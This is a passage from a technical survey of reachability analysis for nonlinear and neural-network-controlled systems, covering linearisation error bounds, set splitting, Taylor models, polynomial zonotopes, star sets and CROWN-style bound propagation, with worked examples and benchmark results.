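The wrapping-free methods of the previous section need linear dynamics. For nonlinear systems, a common approach replaces the dynamics with a linear approximation at each step and adds a bound on the error. Althoff, Stursberg and Buss describe such a method in *Reachability Analysis of Nonlinear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Conservative Linearization* (2008).

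For a function f of one variable, on a set with centre c and half-width r, Taylor's theorem gives

f(x) = f(c) + f′(c)(x − c) + ½f″(ξ)(x − c)²,

where ξ is some point between c and x. The last term is the Lagrange remainder. If the second derivative never exceeds M in size on the set, the remainder lies between −½Mr² and ½Mr². The program applies a linear method to the other terms and adds this interval as if it were a disturbance. The result contains the true set because the interval covers every possible difference between the curve and the line.

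With several variables, the bound for each component of f is ½γᵀJγ, where the vector γ holds the half-widths of the set in each direction and the matrix J holds the largest absolute values of the second derivatives. Althoff and colleagues compute a separate bound for each component. An earlier method applied the largest error in any component to all of them, which could greatly enlarge the set if the system was sensitive to errors in a component whose real error was small.

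In continuous time the calculation is circular, because the remainder depends on where the system goes during the step, which in turn depends on the remainder. Althoff and colleagues therefore choose an admissible error beforehand, enlarge the linear reachable set to allow for it, and compute the remainder over the enlarged set. If the remainder stays within the admissible error, they accept the step. The algorithm in *Adaptive Reachability Algorithms for Nonlinear Systems Using Abstraction Error Analysis* (Wetzlinger, Kulmburg and colleagues) instead starts from a guess and enlarges that guess until it contains the error computed from it. In *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes*, Kochdumper and Althoff (2019) needed one to three rounds of this on their benchmarks.

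Linearisation also brings back the dependency problem, because the remainder depends on the same state as the linear part. Kochdumper and Althoff illustrate this with dx/dt = −x + x², for x₀ in [−1, 1] and one step of length 1. The linear part contributes 0.368x₀ and the squared term 0.632x₀². Bounding them separately gives [−0.368, 1], but reaching the lower bound would require x₀ to be −1 in the linear part and 0 in the squared term. Bounding them together gives [−0.054, 1]. Taylor models and polynomial zonotopes, which store polynomials instead of only linear terms, can preserve this dependency.

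### How the error can run away

The remainder grows with the square of the set's width, so a set that is slightly too wide can produce an error that widens it further. Consider the system

x⁺ = 0.9 sin x.

Since the sine of x is never larger in size than x itself, every step brings the state at least a tenth closer to zero. Suppose the program linearises around 0, where the slope is 0.9, and uses 0.9 as a bound on the second derivative everywhere. The half-width of the computed set then follows

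r⁺ = 0.9r + 0.45r².

The set shrinks if 0.45r² is less than 0.1r, that is, if r is below about 0.22. Above that value it grows.

| Step | Computed, from ±0.2 | Computed, from ±0.3 | True, from ±0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 15 | 0.15 | 2.5 | 0.06 |
| 18 | 0.14 | 130 | 0.04 |

If the forbidden region begins at 0.5, a check of this kind approves a starting uncertainty of ±0.2 for any number of steps but rejects ±0.3 at the ninth step. By step 18, the range it computes from ±0.3 has grown to ±130, although 0.9 sin x can never exceed 0.9.

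Much of the error comes from using a global bound of 0.9 on the size of the second derivative, −0.9 sin x, which is far smaller near zero. If the program bounds it only over the current set, as Althoff and colleagues do, the threshold rises from 0.22 to 0.48. Using the remainder's exact size would raise it to 0.83. A threshold would still remain because the program allows the remainder to push outwards, although its sign is always opposite to that of x. The lane-keeping check ignored the same kind of dependency in the steering.

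### Splitting the set

If a set is too wide to linearise well, the program can cut it into pieces and linearise each around its own centre. Cutting [−0.3, 0.3] in half gives two pieces of half-width 0.15. Even with the global bound, the remainder falls from 0.0405 to 0.0101. After one step, the outer edge of the computed set is at 0.278, compared with 0.311 without the cut and a true edge of 0.266. Both pieces are below the threshold of 0.22, so they continue to shrink, and one cut is enough to stop the set from growing.

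Splitting also reduces other dependency errors, but more slowly. Jafarpour and colleagues plot bounds for a function that includes the term (x₁ + x₂)², with both variables in [−1, 1]. This form gives the exact bounds, [0, 4], but the expanded form, x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + x₂², gives [−2, 4]. They then divide the starting square into 1,024 equal pieces, which raises the expanded form's lower bound to about −0.24. With 256 pieces, each twice as wide, it would be −0.47, so the error falls only in proportion to the width.

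The main drawback of splitting the set is the number of pieces. The bound ½γᵀJγ contains products of the half-widths of different variables, so reducing it to a quarter generally means halving the set in every direction. This makes 2^d pieces in d dimensions, which is 4 in two dimensions and 1,024 in ten. Halving every side again in ten dimensions makes over a million pieces.

Fewer cuts are often enough. Althoff and colleagues split only when the remainder exceeds the admissible error, and then cut the zonotope along a single generator. To choose the generator, they try each one, compute the remainders of the two halves, and keep the cut with the smallest remainders relative to the admissible error. If one cut is not enough, they repeat the procedure. Each cut adds one set, so the work in later steps grows linearly with the number of cuts. Kochdumper and Althoff write that splitting leads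 to a number of sets exponential in the dimension, which is consistent with this linear growth because the number of cuts needed may grow exponentially with the dimension.

Cutting a zonotope can also be less effective than cutting a box, because the halves may overlap. For example, the interval [−2, 2] can be represented by two generators of length 1. Splitting the interval along one of them gives [−2, 1] and [−1, 2], each three quarters as wide as the original instead of half. Althoff and colleagues recommend reducing the number of generators first, which makes the cut more effective but usually enlarges the set in higher dimensions.

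Dividing the whole state space beforehand is harder still. The survey *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (2014) calls linearisation on a fixed grid of cubes impractical beyond three dimensions, because the reachable set may spread from one cube into exponentially many neighbours. It describes an alternative that builds a region around the current set and uses one linear approximation there. When the set leaves the region, the method undoes the last step and builds a new region. A larger region needs rebuilding less often but increases the approximation error.

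*OVERT* (2021), which presents a verifier for neural controllers, points out that the pieces do not depend on each other, so several processors can work on them at once. However, *Reachability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems after Koopman Operator Linearization* (2021) reports that splitting too often can slow verification down, because each piece may need its own solver query.

In published tests, proofs that failed without splitting have succeeded with it. The Van der Pol oscillator is a standard nonlinear system whose trajectories settle into a loop. To prove that the loop is stable, a verifier can show that the reachable set after one circuit lies inside the starting set. Althoff and colleagues proved this in 76 s using zonotopes and splitting. Kochdumper and Althoff later analysed the oscillator without splitting, and neither zonotopes nor quadratic zonotopes, a simpler kind of polynomial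 set, were tight enough for the proof. The two papers used different time steps, so this is not a controlled comparison.

Kochdumper and Althoff's test on a vehicle drivetrain with 11 state variables is more direct. The engine torque had to stay at or above 59 Nm from 1.5 s onwards. With zonotopes and quadratic zonotopes, they could verify this only by splitting the reachable sets, which took 221 s and 93 s respectively. With their sparse polynomial zonotopes, they needed no splitting, and the proof took 15 s.

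## Taylor models and polynomial zonotopes

Splitting reduces dependency errors by making the sets smaller. Another approach keeps the set whole and describes it with polynomials in a few shared variables. Take x between 0 and 1 again, and write it as x = 0.5 + 0.5α, with α between −1 and 1. Then

x(1 − x) = (0.5 + 0.5α)(0.5 − 0.5α) = 0.25 − 0.25α².

Since α² lies between 0 and 1, this gives the exact range, [0, 0.25], where interval arithmetic gave [0, 1]. The polynomial is also useful in later calculations. Adding x to it gives 0.75 + 0.5α − 0.25α², whose range is [0, 1]. A program that kept only the interval [0, 0.25] would get [0, 1.25], because the interval doesn't record that x(1 − x) is zero when x is 1.

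### Curved sets

Polynomials can also describe curved sets. Suppose a system can end up at any point (α, α²) with α between −1 and 1, which is part of a parabola. The smallest axis-aligned box around this curve spans −1 to 1 horizontally and 0 to 1 vertically, so it contains the point (0, 0.8). The curve misses that point because its height is 0 at α = 0. If there is an obstacle at (0, 0.8), a check that uses the box reports a collision and rejects a safe action.

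Even the tightest convex set containing the curve would intersect the obstacle. The curve has a point at height 0.8 on either side, and any convex set containing both points must also contain the line segment between them, which runs through the obstacle.

Such shapes arise even in simple models. *Reachability Analysis for Linear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Huang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) uses a car with an unknown turning rate as its example. Suppose the car drives at 10 m/s and turns at a constant rate of up to 90° per second in either direction. After one second it is 10 m ahead if it went straight, or 6.4 m ahead and 6.4 m to one side if it turned at the maximum rate. The possible positions form an arc. Any convex enclosure of the arc also contains the point 7 m straight ahead, where the car cannot be at that moment, so an obstacle passing through that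 point at that moment causes a false rejection.

### One step with a Taylor model

A Taylor model consists of a polynomial p and an interval I for each state variable. It represents the set

{p(a) + e : a ∈ D, e ∈ I},

where D is a box, usually the set of starting states. The polynomial describes how the current state depends on the starting state, and the interval, called the remainder, covers everything that the polynomial leaves out.

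Consider dx/dt = x², with a starting value a between −0.5 and 0.5 and a time step of 0.1. The solution satisfies

x(t) = a + ∫₀ᵗ x(s)² ds.

The program first finds a polynomial by substituting the guess x = a into the right-hand side, which gives a + a²t. A second substitution would add the terms a³t² and a⁴t³/3, but suppose the program stops after the first.

Next it must validate a remainder, and as with linearisation, this calculation is circular. The program guesses that the true solution stays within ±0.001 of the polynomial a + a²t, and substitutes the polynomial plus this interval into the right-hand side. The result differs from the polynomial by up to 0.00138, so the guess was too small. With a guess of ±0.0015, the result differs by at most 0.00143, which fits inside the guess. A fixed-point theorem then guarantees that the true solution stays within ±0.0015 of the polynomial for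 every starting value and at every time during the step. The largest actual error is 0.0013. If the program had also kept the term a³t², a remainder of about 0.00007 would have been enough.

At the end of the step the state is a + 0.1a² + e, where e is the remainder. The second step squares this expression and produces

a + 0.2a² + 0.02a³ + 0.001a⁴,

plus terms that contain remainders. The degree can double at every step, so after ten steps it could exceed 1,000. The program therefore truncates the polynomial. If it keeps terms up to degree 2, it bounds the other two by ±0.0026 and adds this to the remainder, which is more than the whole error of the first step.

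A higher degree limit loses less precision but requires more storage. A polynomial of degree 4 in ten variables has up to 1,001 coefficients, and the program needs one such polynomial for each state variable.

Linearisation simplifies the differential equation first, whereas a Taylor model approximates the solution directly.

### Why the remainder can still wrap

The polynomial part of a Taylor model avoids the wrapping effect because each step gives a new polynomial in the same starting variables, but the remainder is still subject to it because it is an axis-aligned box.

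For the weight on a spring with 16 steps per turn, boxes grow by a factor of 72 per turn. A remainder of one millionth therefore grows to about 0.4 after three turns and 27 after four. Since only the remainder wraps and not the whole set, the error takes longer to become large than with plain boxes.

Shrink wrapping removes the remainder by enlarging the polynomial part until it covers both. Suppose the polynomial part is a square of half-width 1, tilted by 45°, and the remainder is an upright box of half-width 10⁻⁶. Enlarging the square by a factor of about 1 + 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ makes it contain their sum. The program can then set the remainder to zero and treat the enlarged square as a polynomial in later steps. If it did this at each of 1,000 steps with errors of this size, the square would grow by about 0.14%.

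The enlargement is much greater if the polynomial part is thin. For the narrow parallelogram with edges (1, 0) and (1, 0.01), a vertical error of ±0.01 requires enlargement by a factor of 2, as it did when the parallelogram was the enclosure. Strong curvature also increases the enlargement needed, because the enlarged curved set must still cover every point of the original.

Preconditioning keeps the remainder but represents it along better axes. The program writes the state as x = c + Cy, where C is a matrix, and stores a Taylor model for y. It computes the next step in terms of y, which ranges over a box of standard size, then chooses a new matrix C and moves the rest of the result into the Taylor model for y. The remainder is now a box with edges along the columns of C. If the program takes C from a QR decomposition, as in Lohner's method, wrapping no longer enlarges the remainder in the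 example of the weight on the spring.

However, such a remainder shares the weakness of Lohner's rectangles and would also grow under Kühn's six maps. Disturbances add to the difficulty because each step introduces a new unknown, which goes into the remainder unless the program gives it its own variable.

### Sparse polynomial zonotopes

A polynomial zonotope replaces the remainder box with a zonotope, which a program can rotate without enclosing it again. Kochdumper and Althoff define their sparse version as the set of all points

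c + Σᵢ (α₁^E(1,i) · … · α_p^E(p,i)) gᵢ + Σⱼ βⱼhⱼ,

where all the factors αₖ and βⱼ lie between −1 and 1. The vector c is the centre, or starting point. The vectors gᵢ are the dependent generators, and column i of the exponent matrix E lists the powers of the α factors that multiply gᵢ. The vectors hⱼ are the independent generators. Each has its own factor βⱼ, which appears nowhere else.

The parabola has the centre (0, 0), the dependent generators (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the exponent matrix [1 2]. One of Kochdumper and Althoff's own examples is

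(4, 4) + α₁(2, 0) + α₂(1, 2) + α₁³α₂(2, 2) + β₁(1, 0).

The columns of its exponent matrix are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, 1). The representation is called sparse because it stores only the combinations of powers that occur. An earlier version stored every combination up to a fixed degree, which requires 30,045,015 generators for 20 factors and degree 10.

Multiplying the set by a matrix is exact, since the program only multiplies the centre and the generators. There are two ways to add sets. The Minkowski sum treats them as unrelated and gives their factors new labels. The "exact sum" keeps the labels, so a shared factor has the same value in both sets. In an example by Huang and colleagues, an upright square of half-width 1 is added to a copy of itself turned by 45° and stretched by √2. The Minkowski sum has an area of 28. The exact sum, which adds each point only to its own image, has an area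 of 20.

Squaring is exact too if there are no independent generators. The program multiplies every generator by itself and by every other, adding their exponents, so 50 generators give up to 2,500 before it merges terms with the same powers. If there are independent generators, it encloses all the terms that contain them in a zonotope, which is faster but looser.

These operations add generators, so the program must reduce their number. It picks the shortest generators, encloses their terms in a zonotope, and replaces that zonotope with a box, which it adds to the independent generators. It uses the range [0, 1] for terms with only even powers, which are never negative, and [−1, 1] for all others. This reduction replaces the degree limit of a Taylor model. Terms with high powers usually have short generators, so they tend to disappear first, but one with a long generator can stay. Kochdumper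 and Althoff suggest keeping up to 50 generators per dimension.

After many reductions, most of the set may consist of independent generators, which no longer record any dependency on the starting state. Kochdumper and Althoff then restructure the set by enclosing the independent generators in a box and giving each side of the box a new α factor. The program can track the new factors exactly from then on, but restructuring does not recover the lost dependencies. Each restructuring also enlarges the set a little, so doing it too often makes the result worse. Shrink wrapping has the same purpose, but it enlarges the existing polynomial instead of adding factors.

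Every set that a Taylor model describes is also a polynomial zonotope. To convert one, a program rescales the variables to the range from −1 to 1 and turns the remainder into independent generators parallel to the axes. Not every polynomial zonotope can be described by a Taylor model, because independent generators may point in any direction. The conversion can require a lot of computation, since substituting the rescaled variables into a polynomial may produce a number of terms exponential in the number of variables.

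The α factors can also stand for unknown parameters, which helps with the uncertain matrices that cause wrapping in earlier methods. Huang and colleagues write the uncertain matrix as A₀ + ρ₁A₁ + … + ρ_w A_w, with factors ρ between −1 and 1. Multiplying this matrix by a polynomial zonotope produces products of ρ and α factors, which a polynomial zonotope can represent exactly. They report tighter sets than earlier methods on two benchmarks, including a vehicle platoon with nine state variables.

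The α factors still refer to the starting state, so a program can also substitute particular values for them to find where those starting states lead. This is useful for extracting safe actions. Kochdumper and colleagues use it to obtain the reachable set of a smaller starting set without repeating the analysis. The result is still an over-approximation because the independent generators remain.

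### Constraints on the factors

Polynomial zonotopes cannot represent every intersection or union of two sets exactly. Intersections matter for hybrid systems, where only the part of the reachable set that meets a switching condition enters the next mode. In *Constrained Polynomial Zonotopes*, Kochdumper and Althoff (2020) represent intersections and unions exactly by requiring the factors to satisfy polynomial equations.

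For example, suppose that only the part of the parabola up to the height 0.25 is needed. The program adds a second factor α₂, also between −1 and 1, and the equation

α₁² = 0.125 + 0.125α₂.

The right-hand side ranges from 0 to 0.25, so α₁ must lie between −0.5 and 0.5. The description of the curve stays the same.

The table, which follows the paper's comparison, shows which operations always give a set of the same type.

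| Set type | Minkowski sum | Convex hull | Quadratic map | Intersection | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zonotope | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Polytope | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Taylor model | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Polynomial zonotope | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Constrained polynomial zonotope | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The paper also proves that the time for each operation grows at most polynomially with the size of the representation. This bound covers only constructing the new set. Checking whether an intersection is empty requires deciding whether any factors satisfy all the equations, which is hard for general polynomial equations.

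### Checking a curved set against an obstacle

To check a zonotope against a flat wall, the program computes how far the set extends in the direction d perpendicular to the wall, which is d·c + Σ|d·gᵢ|, and compares this number with the wall's position. With a polynomial zonotope, it must maximize a polynomial over all values of the factors. This problem is not convex, so a search can get stuck at a local maximum and underestimate how far the set extends, which would make the check unsound. No known algorithm solves all such problems quickly.

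Programs therefore compute an upper bound on the maximum, and this last step can reintroduce the dependency problem. Bounding 0.75 + 0.5α − 0.25α² term by term gives [0, 1.25] again. Rewriting it in Bernstein polynomials, a basis whose coefficients bound the polynomial's range, gives the exact range [0, 1], but Bernstein bounds are not always exact. Huang and colleagues study the special case in which all exponents are 0 or 1. The maximum then occurs at a corner, where every factor is −1 or 1, but 20 factors already give over a million corners. Their optimisation algorithm uses this structure, and they report that it is more efficient than the previous best method.

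Another option is to split the set at the end. For the parabola, the zonotope enclosure is the same box as before and contains the obstacle at (0, 0.8). Now suppose the program cuts the range of α at 0. On the right half, α = 0.5 + 0.5γ, and the curve becomes

(0.5 + 0.5γ, 0.25 + 0.5γ + 0.25γ²).

Replacing γ² with its range [0, 1] gives a slanted parallelogram that reaches no higher than 0 on the vertical axis. The same is true of the left half, so one split is enough to show that the set misses the obstacle. With axis-aligned boxes instead of parallelograms, the program would have to halve each piece again.

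Splitting at this stage takes less computation than splitting during the analysis because the program does not have to propagate the pieces through later time steps. The error from the final enclosure does not spread either, because no later step uses the enclosure. Le Guernic and colleagues could use boxes for the same reason, since they never multiplied those sets again. But a set may have dozens of factors, and cutting the ranges of 30 of them in half makes over a billion pieces. The program must therefore choose which factors to cut, and if it runs out of time before it shows that the set misses the obstacle, the check rejects the action.

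### Published comparisons

Kochdumper and Althoff tested sparse polynomial zonotopes on several systems. On the Van der Pol oscillator, they used the same starting set and time step of 0.005 s for all three representations. Another system was a spacecraft that must dock without leaving a cone or exceeding 3.3 m/min, and must not hit the station if it aborts. For the spacecraft, they compared their computation time with results from a 2019 competition between verification tools.

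| System | State variables | Representation (tool) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | Zonotopes | 9.33 s |
| | | Quadratic zonotopes | 13.38 s |
| | | Sparse polynomial zonotopes | 16.52 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | Sparse polynomial zonotopes | 10.1 s |
| | | Zonotopes (CORA) | 11.8 s |
| | | Taylor models (Flow*) | 18.7 s |
| | | Taylor models (Ariadne) | 172 s |
| | | Zonotopes (DynIbex) | 294 s |
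| | | Zonotopes (Isabelle/HOL) | 295 s |
| Gene network | 12 | Sparse polynomial zonotopes | 6 s |
| | 48 | Sparse polynomial zonotopes | 122 s |

The oscillator gives the clearest comparison. The extra precision that allowed the stability proof mentioned earlier almost doubled the computing time compared with zonotopes. The spacecraft times are harder to interpret because the competitors used their own computers and different programming languages. Times for tools with the same representation differ by a factor of 25, so the implementation evidently matters more than the choice of set. In the gene network, computing time rose about 20-fold when the number of variables quadrupled, which is much slower than exponential growth.

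These comparisons show set sizes only in plots. After 3.15 s, the oscillator's computed set closely follows the curved shape of the true set, but this run used a time step of 0.0001 s, one-fiftieth of the step in the timed comparison.

### Chebyshev polynomials for wide sets

A Taylor polynomial is most accurate at the centre of a set and can be very inaccurate at its edges. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) keeps the sparse polynomial zonotopes but replaces Taylor polynomials with Chebyshev polynomials fitted to the whole range the set covers.

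The difference matters for functions such as the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), a smooth switch between 0 and 1 that is common in neural networks. It is smooth for all real numbers but infinite at the complex numbers ±πi. A Taylor series around 0 converges only up to the distance of the nearest such point, which is π, or about 3.14. On a wider set, adding terms makes the approximation worse. A Chebyshev approximation converges on an interval of any width as long as no such point lies on the interval itself, although wider intervals need a higher degree. These are the largest errors for the sigmoid between −4 and 4:

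| Degree | Taylor | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 0.0018 |
| 32 | 700 | 0.00000000006 |

The improvement is much smaller when a set passes through a feedback loop many times. For a pendulum and two oscillators with nonlinear damping, the Chebyshev version at degree 4 could handle starting sets 1.07 to 1.22 times as wide as those the Taylor version could. Xie and Alanwar attribute the limit to the remainder, which both versions enclose in a box at every step. In tests at high degree, the true sets stayed small and finally shrank to a point, but both computed sets diverged once the box was about 1 wide. Xie and Alanwar suggest Lohner's QR method as a remedy but have not yet tried it.

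Even a small improvement can change a verdict. For each of the two damped oscillators, they found a starting set for which the Taylor version's bounds grew uncontrollably after about 20 of 100 steps, while the Chebyshev version proved the system safe. Splitting the starting set would also have helped. In one test just below the Chebyshev version's limit, the Taylor version covered the same set after a single split, though this doubled the computing time.

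The Chebyshev version gains nothing over the Taylor version on polynomial dynamics, because polynomial zonotopes need no approximation of the functions. In 280 paired runs on such systems, the two versions gave identical results. They also agreed to eight digits on published benchmarks with neural controllers, until Xie and Alanwar made the starting sets many times wider. In feedback loops, the Chebyshev version's advantage was 1.33 to 1.38 in their first experiments, but it fell to between 1.09 and 1.22 when they gave the Taylor version better error bounds.

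Their proofs apply to systems that move in discrete steps. If the real system moves continuously, the analysis must add a bound on the discrete model's error and cover the time between steps.

### Systems known only from data

The methods so far assume known dynamics. In *Data-Driven Nonconvex Reachability Analysis using Exact Set Propagation*, Zhang, Niazi and colleagues (2026) instead compute the set of all models that fit measured data, and then the states that any of these models could reach.

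Suppose that x⁺ = θx + w, where θ is unknown and the noise w stays between −0.1 and 0.1. If a state of 1 was followed by 0.6, then θ lies between 0.5 and 0.7. If a state of 2 was followed by 1.3, then θ lies between 0.6 and 0.7. Each new measurement can rule out values of θ but never adds any, so the program can tighten its predictions by intersecting the sets as data arrive.

The program predicts the next state by multiplying the set of models by the set of states. Earlier methods used constrained zonotopes, which cannot represent this product exactly, so they enclosed it in a larger set at every step. Zhang and colleagues add polynomial constraints to the set of matrices and show that its product with a constrained polynomial zonotope is another constrained polynomial zonotope. Their method therefore adds no enclosure error and can represent non-convex sets. In their examples, its results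 were considerably less conservative than those of earlier methods with the same kind of guarantee.

They stress that "exact" refers only to these set operations, not to the true reachable set. If a wide range of models fits the data, the prediction is also wide, and only more data or less noise can narrow it. The method assumes discrete time, a known bound on the noise, and linear or polynomial dynamics. If the noise exceeds its bound, the program may discard the true model, and the check is no longer sound.

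Exact multiplication also makes the representation grow quickly. In the formula by Huang and colleagues for the simpler case without constraints, multiplying a matrix set by a state set, each with ten generators, gives a product with 120 generators. Two more multiplications by matrix sets of the same size give 1,330 and then 14,640, unless some terms can be merged. Over a long horizon, a program would have to reduce the number of generators, and each reduction would bring back some of the over-approximation that the exact product avoids.

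## Loose bounds on neural network controllers

The controllers so far have followed simple formulas, but a neural network has no short formula. A verifier must bound the network's outputs over a whole set of states before it can compute where the system goes next. The network alternates between linear layers, which multiply their inputs by fixed weights and add constants, and activation functions, which are nonlinear. The most common activation function, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. A linear layer maps a zonotope exactly to another zonotope, so the looseness arises at the activations.

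### One small network

The network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes the absolute value of x, so for x between −1 and 1 its true range is [0, 1]. Interval propagation, which computes each neuron's range separately, gives both neurons the range [0, 1] and adds these to get [0, 2]. This is the dependency problem again, since an output of 2 would require x to be 1 in one neuron and −1 in the other.

A linear relaxation encloses each neuron between straight lines instead. If a neuron's input y can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, then

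ReLU(y) ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l), ReLU(y) ≥ 0 and ReLU(y) ≥ y.

The three lines form a triangle around the graph of ReLU. With l = −1 and u = 1, the upper lines for the two neurons are 0.5 + 0.5x and 0.5 − 0.5x. When the program adds them, x cancels and the upper bound is 1. The lower bound is 0, so the relaxation recovers the exact range.

Only undecided neurons, whose input can have either sign, need a triangle. If the input is never negative, ReLU returns it unchanged, and if it is never positive, ReLU returns 0. Neither case causes any error.

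### The network in the loop

Two such neurons can also implement the lane-keeping controller that steers half of the car's distance x back towards the centre at each step:

u = −0.5 ReLU(x) + 0.5 ReLU(−x) = −0.5x.

The next position is x + u, so a set with half-width r should shrink to 0.5r. A program that bounds the network by intervals and then adds x gets 1.5r, as before. A program that carries linear bounds through the network and the addition together does better, but how much better depends on a choice. To bound x + u from above, it needs a lower line for ReLU(x), and any line αx with α between 0 and 1 is valid. The result is

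x + u ≤ (0.75 − 0.5α)x + 0.25r.

With α = 0 the bound is r, so the set never shrinks. With α = 1 it is 0.5r, which is exact.

A loose network bound that is harmless alone can make the computed set grow when the dynamics add their own error. Suppose the car's motion includes a small nonlinear term that the program encloses in ±0.1r², where r is the set's half-width. With α = 1, each step changes the half-width to 0.5r + 0.1r², and it falls from 1 m to about 2 mm in ten steps. With α = 0, each step changes it to r + 0.1r², and it reaches 6.1 m. The loose network bound keeps the set wide, which increases the error from the dynamics, and that error widens the next input to the network.

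### Star sets

A star set, or star, consists of a centre c, basis vectors v₁, …, v_m, and constraints on their coefficients:

{c + α₁v₁ + … + α_m v_m : Cα ≤ d}.

The matrix C and the vector d express the constraints, which are usually linear, as here. If the constraints only keep each coefficient between −1 and 1, the star is a zonotope. Further constraints can cut it into any bounded convex polytope. A linear layer changes the centre and basis vectors but not the constraints. The tool NNV, which Xie and Alanwar list among the verifiers for closed loops, uses stars.

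A program can pass a star through ReLU exactly by splitting it into two copies at each undecided neuron. In one copy, it adds the constraint that the neuron's input is at least 0 and leaves that coordinate unchanged. In the other, it adds the opposite constraint and sets the coordinate to 0.

In the small network, the linear layer turns x into the pair (x, −x). The possible pairs form a star with centre (0, 0), one basis vector (1, −1), and α between −1 and 1. Splitting at the first neuron gives one star with α ≥ 0 and one with α ≤ 0. The second neuron needs no split, because the sign of α also determines whether it is active. After the ReLUs, the two stars become the segments from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and from (0, 0) to (0, 1). Adding the coordinates gives [0, 1] for each segment.

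In general, each undecided neuron can double the number of stars, so 20 undecided neurons could produce over a million. Many combinations of neuron states are often impossible, as they were here. In a single layer with four inputs, 20 neurons can divide the input space into at most 6,196 regions. But in a feedback loop, every star from one step enters the network again at the next, so the number of stars multiplies from step to step.

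The approximate star avoids the split. For each undecided neuron, the program adds one coefficient, which stands for the neuron's output, and three constraints that confine it to the triangle. The result is still a single star, but it includes every point of the triangle, most of which the neuron can never produce. The program must also solve a linear optimisation problem to find how far an approximate star extends in some direction.

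### Linear bound propagation

The CROWN family of verifiers, which began with an algorithm from 2018, avoids these optimisation problems. The procedure, which Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, starts at the output and works backwards. For an upper bound, the program replaces each neuron with a positive coefficient by its upper line and each neuron with a negative coefficient by its lower line. It then writes the neurons' inputs in terms of the previous layer, collects the terms, and repeats. When it reaches the network's input, it has a single linear function a·x + b that lies above the output everywhere on the input box. The maximum of this function is easy to find because each coordinate of x takes whichever end of its range gives the larger value.

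Collecting terms allowed x to cancel in the small network. The whole pass takes about as long as the backward pass that computes gradients during training. The program also needs the limits l and u for every undecided neuron, which it can get by applying the same procedure to the part of the network before that neuron.

The approximate star keeps both lower sides of the triangle, but linear bound propagation can use only one lower line per neuron, so a version called α-CROWN adjusts the slopes of these lines by gradient steps. Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, so a bound with a badly chosen slope is less precise but still sound. Linear bound propagation also works for sines, products and other operations with known bounding lines or planes, so a program can propagate bounds through simple dynamics as well as the network.

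### Branch-and-bound

If the bounds are still too loose for a proof, the verifier can split the problem and bound each part separately. In the lane-keeping example with α = 0, splitting the range of x at 0 is enough. On each half, each neuron is either always active or always inactive, so the bound drops from r to the exact value, 0.5r.

Branch-and-bound repeats this until it has proved every piece, found a counterexample, or run out of time. The verifier α,β-CROWN first searches for a counterexample by following gradients, then tries a single pass of bounds, and only then starts to split. The simplest rule is to split the longest side of a box. Li and colleagues usually prefer to split the side with the largest product of its length and its coefficient in the linear bound, since a long side that hardly affects the output is not worth splitting. A graphics processor can bound tens of thousands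 of pieces at once.

The verifier can also split on a neuron, assuming in one branch that its input is positive and in the other that it is negative. Plain linear bounds treat each neuron separately, so they cannot use this assumption elsewhere in the network. The β in the verifier's name refers to multipliers that include the assumption in the other bounds.

### What the analysis remembers between steps

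The controller acts at every step, so bounding one pass through the network is not enough. Suppose a cart's position p and velocity v both start between −1 and 1. In each step the cart moves by v, and the controller sets the next velocity to −p. After two steps the position is (p + v) − p = v, which lies between −1 and 1. A program that stores a box (one range per variable) after each step computes [−2, 2] for the position and [−1, 1] for the velocity after the first step, then adds them to get [−3, 3] for the position after the second.

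Researchers call the step-by-step method concrete reachability. Symbolic reachability bounds the state at each later time with linear functions of the starting state and the disturbances, so p can cancel across steps. Its bounds are tighter, but each calculation covers a longer chain of networks. Verifiers often run the concrete method first and use the symbolic one only where a check fails.

The symbolic method still partly depends on the boxes, because it needs a range for every neuron and nonlinear term to draw the enclosing lines, and those ranges come from the concrete run. If the boxes are very wide, the lines are loose as well.

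### CLIPPER

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents CLIPPER, a tool that combines most of these techniques. The tool puts the network and the dynamics for all time steps into one calculation and applies linear bound propagation to the whole.

Linear bound propagation needs a pair of planes around each nonlinear term in the dynamics. CLIPPER starts from a grid of points with lower and upper values that enclose the function when interpolated. It then fits one plane below all the lower values and one above all the upper values. For x² with grid points at −1, 0 and 1, the lower values |x| − 0.25 and upper values |x| give a valid enclosure. A single pair of lines around it must be far apart, for example at −0.25 and 1. If CLIPPER splits the range at 0, the lines x − 0.25 and x enclose the right half, and the gap falls from 1.25 to 0.25.

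CLIPPER's branch-and-bound can cut the state at any time step, whereas the usual input splitting cuts only the starting set. Each cut tightens every enclosure that depends on the coordinate being cut. CLIPPER can also split on neurons. It chooses among these options by using gradients to estimate how much each would improve the bound. With 96 pieces each, cutting at intermediate steps gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller in volume than cutting only the starting set, and took 15% to 25% longer.

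The tests use 12 instances from nine systems, taken from the neural controller benchmarks of ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition between verification tools. The *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025) describes these benchmarks. Akinwande and colleagues converted all of them to discrete time, so the proofs do not cover the motion between steps. Four of the 12 specifications are false, and for these the comparison only measures how long each tool takes to compute its sets.

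By this count, CLIPPER solves 10 instances, CORA 8, and immrax, which is based on interval analysis, 7. CROWN-Reach, which combines CROWN bounds with Taylor models, solves 4. OvertPoly and OVERTVerify, which encode the whole system as an optimisation problem with yes-or-no variables, also solve 4 each. The table shows the eight specifications that hold, with times in seconds. A dash means the tool failed or its sets were too loose, and "n/a" means it could not handle the system.

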